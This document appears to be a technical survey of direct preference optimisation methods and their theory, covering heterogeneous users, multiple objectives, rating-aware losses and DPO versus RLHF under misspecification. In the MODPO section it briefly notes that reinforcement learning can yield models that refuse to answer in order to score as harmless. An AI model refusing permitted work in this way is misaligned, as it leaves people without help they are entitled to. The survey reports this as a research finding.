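*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes asking users to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two. If half of all users score three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2, every pair splits 50:50, as it would if users had no preference. When users see all three answers, the middle one wins only 12% of the time, because each half has a favourite at one end. Indifferent users would pick it a third of the time. The three-way choice therefore reveals the division, even though each user still clicks only once.

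Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that this works in general. If enough users each make one choice from three or more options, the whole distribution of preferences can be identified. The theorem requires that each person's score be a weighted sum of known features of the answer, that the features vary enough, and that the answers people see don't depend on their tastes. It is an open question whether the theorem extends to the more complicated rewards that language models learn.

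They also give a way to train on such data, called EM-DPO after the expectation–maximisation algorithm in statistics. It starts with several copies of the fine-tuned model, one for each supposed type of user, and alternates two steps. First it uses how well each copy predicts a user's choices to estimate how likely that user is to belong to each type. Then it trains every copy with DPO, giving more weight to the users who probably belong to its type. Suppose there are two equally common types, and one copy gives each of a user's choices a probability of 0.7 and the other gives each 0.4. After one choice the user has a 64% chance of belonging to the first type, and after three the chance is 84%, so it helps to know which choices came from the same person.

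If the system can't tell which group a new user belongs to, it needs one policy for everybody. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the score its own best policy would give it minus the score it gets from the shared policy, so adding a constant to all of the group's scores doesn't change its regret.

Their experiments moderately support the idea. In one, simulated users, each with one of three personalities, made a single choice between short self-descriptions such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities were exact opposites. The table shows how often the best available copy ranked a held-out pair correctly for each personality.

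| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (its opposite) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate DPO models, true types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three options helped the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but made results slightly worse for the third. They achieved only about a quarter of the gain that would have come from knowing the true types. A second experiment used real polling data to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with ordinary choices between two options. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with differences of at most three points. The combined policy did better on fairness, cutting the largest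 regret from 3.18 to 1.73. Shirali and colleagues object that the algorithm adds considerable complexity and has no guarantees, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that its result depends on its initialisation.

### Letting the strength of preferences vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, leave the data as they are and change the loss. Standard DPO uses the same beta for every pair, which amounts to assuming that everyone reacts equally sharply to a given difference in quality. MixDPO treats beta as a random quantity, learns its distribution during training, and averages the predicted probability over it:

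$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_w) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Imai and colleagues tried log-normal and gamma distributions, both of which allow only positive values. The change adds little training time, about 2% with the log-normal and 10% with the gamma.

They trained two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' answers with those of the same models after supervised fine-tuning alone. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won on two of their three datasets. PRISM contains judgements, many on controversial topics, from more than 1,500 people, while HH-RLHF comes from a narrower pool of raters.

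| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Pythia's gain of 11.2 points on PRISM, a dataset designed to capture differences in people's values, is large, but Llama gained less than 3 points. Imai and colleagues argue that MixDPO reverts to ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform, but that is hard to reconcile with the gamma version's losses of 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. The log-normal version looks safer.

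They also propose using the learned spread of beta to measure how much a dataset's labellers differ. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since variation in answer length can change a fitted scale of this kind even when people's preferences stay equally strong.

MixDPO can describe a group that cares less than another about the same difference. As Imai and colleagues make clear, it cannot describe a group that wants the opposite, because that would take a negative beta. In the summary example, readers who want long summaries and readers who want short ones would still share a single ranking.

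## Can one loss learn from several aims and several kinds of feedback?

Feedback can conflict even when it comes from one person. A reader may find one answer more helpful than another but also more dangerous, so her choice depends on which quality she is judging. Developers want answers to be both helpful and safe, and they collect feedback in several forms, such as paired comparisons, ratings out of ten, and the thumbs up or down that users give a chatbot. DPO and ORPO accept only pairs with a chosen and a rejected answer, so developers have to convert other feedback into such pairs.

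### What a chosen/rejected label leaves out

UltraFeedback, a public dataset often used in preference-training experiments, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4's ratings of the answers include separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. To prepare the data for DPO, developers often take the highest-rated answer as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. The resulting pair doesn't record how far apart the ratings were, so a 9 and an 8 are treated the same as a 9 and a 2.

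Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that DPO pushes the two answers in a pair apart, which makes sense if one is good and the other is poor. If both are good, the model should imitate both, and if both are poor, it should avoid both, but the preference label doesn't show which case applies. Weak preferences are common. Nath, Volozin and colleagues report in *DPL* (2025) that GPT-4 rated the two answers about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs.

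In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can recover how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a label computed from ratings always goes to the higher-rated answer. Nath and colleagues point out that when one answer always wins, the best-fitting score gap is infinite. The pair rated 9 and 8 therefore pulls the model towards the same unlimited gap as the pair rated 9 and 2, unless similar pairs elsewhere in the data pull the other way.

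The label also omits the reason for the choice. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes recording the reason with each comparison, partly to help separate real conflicts between aims from labelling mistakes. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) calls the limitation structural because no single score can reproduce two rankings that disagree. This is true once the comparisons have been pooled, but a developer who keeps the helpfulness and safety comparisons separate still has both rankings.

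### The dataset sets the trade-off

Suppose answer A explains in detail how to pick a lock, and answer B gives only general advice. A helpfulness dataset marks A as better and a safety dataset marks B. If a developer mixes the two equally, A wins half the comparisons, and DPO learns no preference between them. If 70% of the pairs come from the helpfulness dataset, the fitted gap is

$$\log \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

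in favour of A. Nobody has decided that helpfulness matters more; there were simply more labels for it. If the mixture had 7,000 helpfulness pairs and 3,000 safety pairs, another 3,000 safety pairs would cut the gap to 0.15, although no labeller had changed their mind.

DPO amplifies this majority like any other. With a beta of 0.1 and a neutral reference model, A becomes about 4,800 times as likely as B. A model trained with ORPO at $\lambda = 0.1$ would produce A about 68% of the time, so the dataset proportions set the trade-off there too.

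A single reward model trained on the same mixture would learn the same gap of 0.85, so ordinary two-stage RLHF doesn't avoid the problem. A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each aim and combine their scores with explicit weights. Suppose labellers judging helpfulness choose A 88% of the time, a lead of 2 points, while labellers judging safety choose B 95% of the time, a lead of 3 points. B leads by 0.5 points overall with equal weights, but A leads by 0.5 with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Changing the weights requires retraining the policy but no new labels.

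How much this matters depends on the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares how pairs of reward models for different aims rank the same answers. On dialogue, the two rankings systematically conflicted, so improving one quality usually worsened the other. On summaries of Reddit posts, the rankings matched about half the time, as two unrelated rankings would, and there was little conflict. For one pair of aims, even policies trained separately for different weightings differed only slightly.

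### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to several aims. Their method, MODPO, starts from the penalised objective that DPO uses, but the reward is now a weighted total. With two aims, let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1 - w$ the weight on safety. By the same algebra as in DPO, the best policy's implicit reward equals this total, up to a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the safety part and dividing by $w$ leaves the helpfulness reward alone, which helpfulness labels can then train:

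$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta h_{\pi_\theta} - (1-w)\,\Delta r_{\text{safe}}}{w}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the value for the chosen answer minus the value for the rejected one, and $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the score from a safety reward model trained beforehand.

In the lock-picking example with equal weights, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward puts B ahead by 0.5, which is exactly the weighted total of the two scores. This is true even though 88% of the labels in this stage favour A. Weighting the datasets equally is different from weighting the aims equally. If the two datasets were mixed and their DPO losses given equal weight, A would win 46% of the pooled comparisons and B would lead by only 0.14, because the sigmoid compresses strong preferences.

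MODPO needs a dataset labelled by aim and a reward model for every aim except one. The policy still trains with one supervised loss, but the procedure again has a reward-modelling stage, and each new set of weights on the aims requires training another policy.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for each pair of responses. They trained models with six weightings of the two aims and compared the trade-offs with those from reinforcement learning on weighted reward models. When two existing reward models supplied the labels and graded the results, MODPO was at least as good as reinforcement learning overall. It did better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, possibly because reinforcement learning can easily produce models that refuse to answer, which counts as harmless. MODPO also consistently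 beat DPO trained on the mixed datasets with weighted losses. With the original human labels for training and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, it again gave better trade-offs than reinforcement learning, and it used 4 GPU hours per model instead of 13.8.

These are good results for a method without reinforcement learning, but automatic judges scored them, and most involve pairs of aims. Zhou and colleagues did not test mathematical reasoning or conversations with several turns. They also assume that a weighted sum can describe what people want.

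### Keeping the aims apart without a reward model

Later methods try to avoid MODPO's reward models. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model several output heads, one for each aim. A head is the final layer that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Each preference pair trains only the head for its own aim, with an ordinary DPO loss, and the sum of these losses trains the rest of the network. When the model generates an answer, the developer can use one head or a weighted mixture, so changing the mixture doesn't require retraining. The method also needs a label for each pair's aim. With two heads, generation took 13% longer and used 7% more memory.

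They also compared the methods on the part of UltraFeedback where the helpfulness and honesty ratings favour different answers. Trained reward models scored the results, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| One DPO loss on pooled pairs | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| MODPO | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| A DPO model for each aim, with parameters merged | 0.61 | 0.35 |
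| One head for each aim, mixed equally | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Pooling the pairs was worse than doing no preference training. Opposing labels cancelling out can't fully explain this, because that would have left the model near its starting point. The three methods that kept the aims separate all avoided the damage, even though two of them have no reward model in their loss. This suggests that pooling caused the damage, not the absence of a reward model.

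On the full dataset, where many pairs involve no such conflict, pooled DPO scored 0.60 on helpfulness and 0.31 on honesty, while the mixed heads scored 0.64 and 0.37. The heads gave less control over the trade-off than the design might suggest. The helpfulness head scored only half a percentage point higher on helpfulness than the honesty head, and the honesty head's advantage on honesty was equally small.

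Separate reward models still raised scores after training. When Shen and colleagues used a helpfulness reward model to choose among five candidate continuations at each step, helpfulness rose from 0.64 to 0.72 and honesty from 0.37 to 0.46. Reward models also graded the results, so this test favours a method that selects text by reward-model score.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps one output head and changes how the losses combine during training. Each aim has its own DPO loss, and the gradient of each loss determines which change to the parameters reduces it fastest. Using a weighted sum of these gradients can harm one aim unnecessarily. For example, in a model with two parameters, suppose helpfulness improves fastest if the first falls by 4 and the second rises by 1, while safety improves fastest if both rise by 1. The average of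 the two steps lowers the first parameter by 1.5 and raises the second by 1, which makes safety slightly worse, although raising only the second would have improved both aims.

Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, corrects each weighted step to help the aim that benefits least. It caps each aim's contribution to the correction at that aim's chosen weight, because the correction could otherwise favour an aim the developer considers minor. RACO needs a set of weights and pairs labelled by aim, but no reward model. It uses one training run, but its updates no longer follow the gradient of one fixed loss. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety for models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

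Their convergence theorem also shows a limit, since training can settle only at a stationary point of the weighted sum of DPO losses, where the sum's gradient is zero. The correction can lead to a better stationary point, but someone still has to choose the weights, which apply to losses rather than rewards.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces some of the weights with minimum thresholds. It maximises one main aim while keeping the others above their thresholds, and it learns directly from preference pairs. For safety, this may be easier to justify than trading harm off against helpfulness, but the language models tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

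Results on mixed data also suggest that some apparent trade-offs come from the training method. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), two earlier methods trained on a simple mixture of datasets scored above 94% on safety but no more than 71% on helpfulness. The paper's method, MORA, scored 96.5% on safety and 79.1% on helpfulness, so high safety did not require helpfulness as low as the earlier methods produced.

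### Putting the strength of a preference back

If a dataset has ratings, a loss can use them. Viano and colleagues add the rating to the reward in the penalised objective and repeat DPO's derivation. The result, called RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\Delta h_{\pi_\theta} - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta \hat{r}\right)\right]$$

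This is the same method as in MODPO, with a recorded rating in place of a second reward model's score. A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more influence on training. If $\beta_1$ equals $\beta$, the update weight at the start of training is 0.73 for the pair rated 9 and 8 and 0.999 for the pair rated 9 and 2, whereas DPO gives both 0.5. The RDPO weights fall to 0.5 only when the implicit reward gaps reach 1 and 7 respectively, so the two pairs have different targets.

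A second version, ML-RDPO, adds a squared penalty to the ordinary DPO loss for any difference between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap. The two loss terms are separate, so ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings. Both versions train with one loss and no reward model.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. With known methods that use only choices, that amount grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Ratings directly measure the difference in reward between two answers, but choices carry little information about large differences, since labellers pick the better answer 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.9% when it is 7.

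They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the models' answers against GPT-4's on two benchmarks. Among the training methods, RDPO ranked first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the training pairs had ratings. But the methods depend on a sensible level of trust in the ratings. When the researchers swapped the ratings within up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance fell quickly at a high-trust setting and hardly changed at a more cautious one.

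Nath and colleagues' method, Diverse Preference Learning, uses ratings to weight three loss terms for each pair. It is unrelated to Slocum and colleagues' method for reducing majority amplification, though the two papers have almost the same title. The first term imitates the chosen answer, as in ORPO. The second is a preference term based on either ORPO's odds ratio or the length-averaged log probability from SimPO, another single-loss method without a reference model. The third directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, ratings of at least 7 count as accepted and those below 4 as rejected, and these categories determine the weights.

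| Ratings of the pair | Imitate chosen | Preference term | Lower rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 9 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pair rated 9 and 8 now teaches the model only to imitate, and the pair rated 3 and 2 no longer teaches it to write the answer rated 3. The method needs ratings or some substitute for them, and it still trains with one weighted loss.

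Nath and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3-Mini, with six methods and asked GPT-4o which answer was best for each prompt. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4o chose the odds-ratio version's answer 21.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for ORPO and 13.2% for SimPO. The odds-ratio version had no clear advantage on safety. Removing the pairs with equal ratings lowered its performance by about 2 points in separate tests judged by a reward model, which suggests that even pairs without a preference can be useful training data. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over ORPO comes from the ratings and how much from the extra penalty on rejected answers.

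### From pairs to thumbs and ratings

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that DPO's loss can use feedback on single answers. Suppose labellers prefer the first of two answers with probability $p$, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. Since $\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$, the expected DPO loss on the pair splits into two parts:

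$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta) = -\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Delta \; - \; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Only the first part depends on the labels. It is proportional to the difference between two implicit rewards, so it splits into a contribution from each answer. When averaged over the answers it is compared with, an answer's contribution depends on its average win rate minus one half, which is its Borda count shifted to centre on zero. The second part keeps the policy close to the reference model.

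Once each answer has its own score, that score can come from a thumbs up or a rating, minus the average, as well as from comparisons. If 70% of answers receive a thumbs up, a thumbs up counts as +0.3 and a thumbs down as −0.7. The resulting method, PRO, needs no reward model and trains with one loss. Calculating the second part over every possible answer would be impossible, so PRO treats all answers outside the dataset as one combined answer.

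Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, once with pairs and once with the same pairs split into desired and undesired answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, PRO's length-adjusted win rate was 20.2% with pairs and 20.5% with the split labels, compared with 18.4% for DPO. Splitting the pairs therefore did not lower PRO's win rate in this test. On most benchmarks, PRO trained with ratings matched or beat an earlier method designed for ratings.

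PRO can also cope with very unbalanced feedback, but only after tuning. With the original settings, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF with 99% of the desired answers removed had a 5.6% win rate against the dataset's preferred answers. Giving more weight to the part of the loss that needs no labels raised the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the result with all the data.

### Few experiments combine separate sources

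These results offer only limited evidence on training with several sources at once. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated every quality, so the ratings cover several aims but come from a single rater. Guo and colleagues trained on pairs, thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, and ratings in separate runs, and derived the thumbs labels from existing pairs. Viano and colleagues tested missing ratings within one dataset but did not add a second source with its own raters and scale.

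Shen and colleagues came closest to a realistic mixture with a five-headed model trained on both mathematics and UltraFeedback. An answer checker labelled mathematical accuracy, and a judge model rated how engaging the explanations were. Training improved the scores for all five aims, but engagement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 while the other four rose by at most 0.02. They compared the trained model only with the model before training, so the results don't show whether one pooled loss would have done as well. None of these experiments combined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, experts' comparisons and safety ratings in one run and then compared a single-loss method with separate reward models.

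Such a run would also need a common scale. PRO can turn both a thumbs up and a rating of 8 into numbers, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each. Developers who combine scores from separate reward models have to make the same decision, though they can change it later. A single weighting may not suit every prompt either, since safety should presumably count for more in a question about drug doses than in a request for a poem.

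## When does skipping the reward model change the result?

Suppose everyone agrees about which answers are better, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and developers can collect unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers. One score per answer then fully captures these preferences. DPO and two-stage RLHF can still produce different policies, because DPO has to represent the scores with the same network that writes the answers.

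### Two ways to choose a policy

Two-stage RLHF first learns a reward model. It then selects the policy that does best on the penalised objective, out of all those the network can represent. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the recorded choices.

If the network can represent the ideal policy from DPO's derivation, both methods select it, because it predicts choices best and earns the most reward. When no setting of the network's parameters produces that policy, which statisticians call misspecification, each method selects an approximation, and the policy that predicts choices best may not be the one that earns the most reward.

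Gopalan and colleagues prove which compromise DPO makes. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the network can express, $r^*$ the true reward, and $n_{a,a'}$ the number of times labellers compared answers $a$ and $a'$. With enough labels, the implicit reward that DPO learns is

$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'} \, \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(a) - r^*(a')\big) \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(a) - r(a')\big)\Big)$$

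Each KL term measures how far the predicted choice rate for one pair is from the actual rate. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, finding the closest reward the network can express. Pairs with more comparisons count more towards closeness. If labellers compared one pair a thousand times and another ten times, DPO will fit the first pair well even if that worsens its fit to the second.

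When people disagree, the mix of answers in a dataset can change which answer DPO ranks first. If the network has limited capacity, this can happen even when everyone agrees.

### An example with three answers

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $t$, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. It starts at $t = 0$, where every answer has a probability of one third. Raising $t$ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, and lowering it does the opposite, so answers 1 and 2 can never both be more likely than answer 3.

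The implicit reward gap between answers 1 and 3 is $\beta t$, and the true gap is 1, so fitting this pair requires a positive $t$. The implicit gap between answers 1 and 2 is $2\beta t$, and the true gap is −1, so fitting that pair requires a negative $t$. If comparisons of answers 1 and 3 dominate the dataset, DPO sets $\beta t$ close to 1, so $t$ is about 0.5 when $\beta$ is 2. The table shows the resulting policy and those that other methods would produce at the same $\beta$.

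| Policy | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing 1 and 3 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| DPO, comparing all pairs equally | 27% | 41% | 33% | 2.08 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |
| Best policy of any form | 31% | 51% | 19% | 2.32 |

In the second row, DPO makes the best answer less likely and lowers the expected reward below its starting value, even though the labelers are honest and the labels unlimited. RLHF with accurate rewards can't lower the expected reward below its starting value, because leaving the model unchanged is always an option. DPO also reverses the order of the two best answers, which goes further than the better-known failure where training lowers the probability of the chosen answer but widens its lead over the rejected one.

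The reward model in the RLHF row can give each answer any score. If it could only produce scores of the form $(c, -c, 0)$, like the policy's implicit reward, it would make the same mistake, and reinforcement learning would return the same policy as DPO. RLHF does better here because its reward model is less restricted than the policy.

ORPO would also raise $t$ on the lopsided dataset, for an additional reason that would remain even with a more capable network. Its supervised term imitates chosen answers, and answer 2 is rarely among them because it rarely appears in the dataset at all.

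The example is artificial because it has only one parameter and needs very uneven data. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO raises $t$ only when comparisons of answers 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the total. Sampling pairs from the starting policy would give each pair the same share, and DPO would then move $t$ in the right direction. But public datasets often contain answers from other models, so their mix of pairs can be uneven.

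Gopalan and colleagues' general theory also assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy near its starting point, where they can treat the curved set of expressible rewards as flat. The proofs don't cover the much smaller values that developers typically use. In the example, however, DPO still does worse than RLHF at such values, and the gap is wider. With a beta of 0.1, DPO on the lopsided dataset writes answer 1 almost every time, for an expected reward of about 2, while RLHF writes answer 2 almost every time, for a reward of about 3.

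### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix called AuxDPO, which keeps the single loss and doesn't need a reward model. It relies on the fact that a restricted policy can't respond to every feature of the reward. In the example, a small change in $t$ from its starting value moves probability between answers 1 and 2 and leaves answer 3 where it was. Which way RLHF first moves the policy therefore depends only on the reward gap between answers 1 and 2, whatever the reward for answer 3.

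AuxDPO adds an auxiliary number $\delta$ to each answer's implicit reward, to absorb the parts of the true reward that the policy can't act on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AuxDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta h_{\pi_\theta} + \Delta\delta\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

The constraint stops the auxiliary numbers from accounting for anything that should change the policy. In the example, it requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same $\delta$, so the policy alone must account for the gap of −1 between them, which gives $2\beta t = -1$. At $\beta = 2$, $t = -0.25$ whichever pairs labellers compared most often, and the best answer's probability rises to 42%. RLHF would choose a $t$ of about −0.33. The two methods agree more closely as $\beta$ grows.

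For a real language model, AuxDPO learns two auxiliary numbers for each preference pair. Models usually have far more parameters than there are answers in the dataset, so the only way to satisfy the constraint exactly is usually to set every auxiliary number to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, computed one batch at a time, and prevent the auxiliary numbers from shrinking to zero. This version follows the theory less closely.

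They tested it on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some runs on UltraFeedback and others on part of the benchmark used for testing. The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. The table shows the percentage the model answered correctly.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
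| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy below the untrained model's in five of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues report, including history and law, while training with AuxDPO raised it in all ten. On a second measure, whether the model gave a correct or preferred answer a higher probability than a worse one, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. It also beat two other single-loss methods in most cases.

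A 14-point gain on exam questions from training on general chat preferences is surprisingly large, and some of it may come from changes in how the model presents its answers. The theory fits better with the finding that AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially large when training could change only the last block of the network or a small adapter within it, where misspecification should be worst. But none of these tests included two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF that motivated it.

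### Four cases, including one where DPO wins

RLHF uses two networks, a reward model and a policy, and either may be unable to represent its ideal solution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one or both have this limitation, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
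|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Both methods find the best policy | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

Their example for the bottom-left case uses the same family of policies as Gopalan and colleagues' example, but the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and labellers compare every pair equally often. Comparisons of answers 1 and 3 push $t$ up, and comparisons of answers 2 and 3 push it down by the same amount. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy, which produces the bad answer a third of the time, regardless of beta. With a small beta, RLHF moves $t$ far in either direction, and the resulting policy almost always produces one of the two good answers.

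This failure doesn't require uneven data or a large beta. It also persists when the reward is slightly asymmetrical, although Gopalan and colleagues object that it relies on a degenerate, symmetrical reward. If the second answer's reward is 0.9 instead of 1 and beta is 0.1, DPO raises the expected reward only from 0.63 to 0.67, while RLHF reaches nearly 1. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail in the same way, because new data doesn't change which policies the model can represent. This holds even with PILAF, an earlier method for sampling new answers that can bring the online DPO loss close to the RLHF objective.

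Restricting the reward model instead of the policy reverses the result. If the reward model must score answer 3 halfway between the other two, the best fit to the comparisons gives all three the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy uniform. DPO with an unrestricted policy and a beta of 0.1 learns to write each of the good answers about half the time and almost never writes the bad one.

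This could happen in practice because reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues interpret one of DPO's early wins over PPO this way, because the reward model in that experiment started from GPT-2-large, a small 2019 model, and was trained for only three passes over the data.

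When neither the reward model nor the policy is expressive enough, the result depends on which is more limited. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can express implicitly, DPO and RLHF give identical results. Online DPO can then outperform both, because its new comparisons concentrate on answers the current policy generates. This lets it use its limited capacity where accuracy matters most, whereas RLHF's reward model has to fit comparisons of the reference model's answers.

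In all four cases, the method with the better reward performs better because each method returns the best available policy for the reward it has learned, whether explicit or implicit.

### A test with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. They treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward, which let them weaken the reward model and the policy separately. They used the true reward itself as the strong reward model, and for the weak one they trained only the network's last block and output layer. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of the network.

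RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak. DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was strong or weak. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage when both were weak to their reward model being the weaker of the two. When both were strong, online DPO fell behind RLHF as the researchers scaled up the rewards from 0.4 to 4 times their original size. The theory predicts this, because the online DPO loss approximates the RLHF objective less well when rewards vary widely.

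The results match the predictions, but each is an average of only three runs on a small model. The DPO runs were online, so they don't directly show how DPO on a fixed dataset would compare. The strong reward model was perfect, and no developer has a perfect reward model.

### Rewards can be easier to learn than policies

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when the reward model and DPO's policy are both large enough to represent the true preferences. Shi and colleagues explain that a reward model only has to score complete answers, while DPO's policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to account for everything that might follow.

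For example, suppose an answer has two parts, an opening and an ending. A good ending earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. After opening A, the reference model writes a good ending 10% of the time, and after opening B, 50% of the time. A reward model only needs to recognise a good ending. The policy must also learn to prefer opening B, and by how much. With a beta of 1, the value of each opening is

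$$\log(0.9 + 0.1e) \approx 0.16 \ \text{ for A}, \qquad \log(0.5 + 0.5e) \approx 0.62 \ \text{ for B}$$

These values depend on the reference model's output probabilities as well as on the reward, so they can be complex even when the reward is simple.

Shi and colleagues make this precise with a task in which the model writes two tokens. They describe the first token by $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward. The values that DPO has to learn generally involve all $d$ features, because each first token leads to different second tokens. With $n$ preference pairs, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is of order

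$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \ \text{ for reward learning}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \ \text{ for DPO}$$

If 10 out of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same accuracy, ignoring constants. The advantage shrinks when more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a fine-tuned reward model can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 5% of 4,096 features, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many pairs.

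Another limitation is that the theorem proves a clear advantage only for an estimator that is impractical when there are many features. To achieve the $k \log d / n$ rate, the estimator must limit the number of features the reward model may use, which generally means searching through combinations of features. A practical alternative has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which falls much more slowly as $n$ grows. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and by then the practical guarantee is no better than $d/n$. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the estimators to suit the task, and the theorem covers only two tokens.

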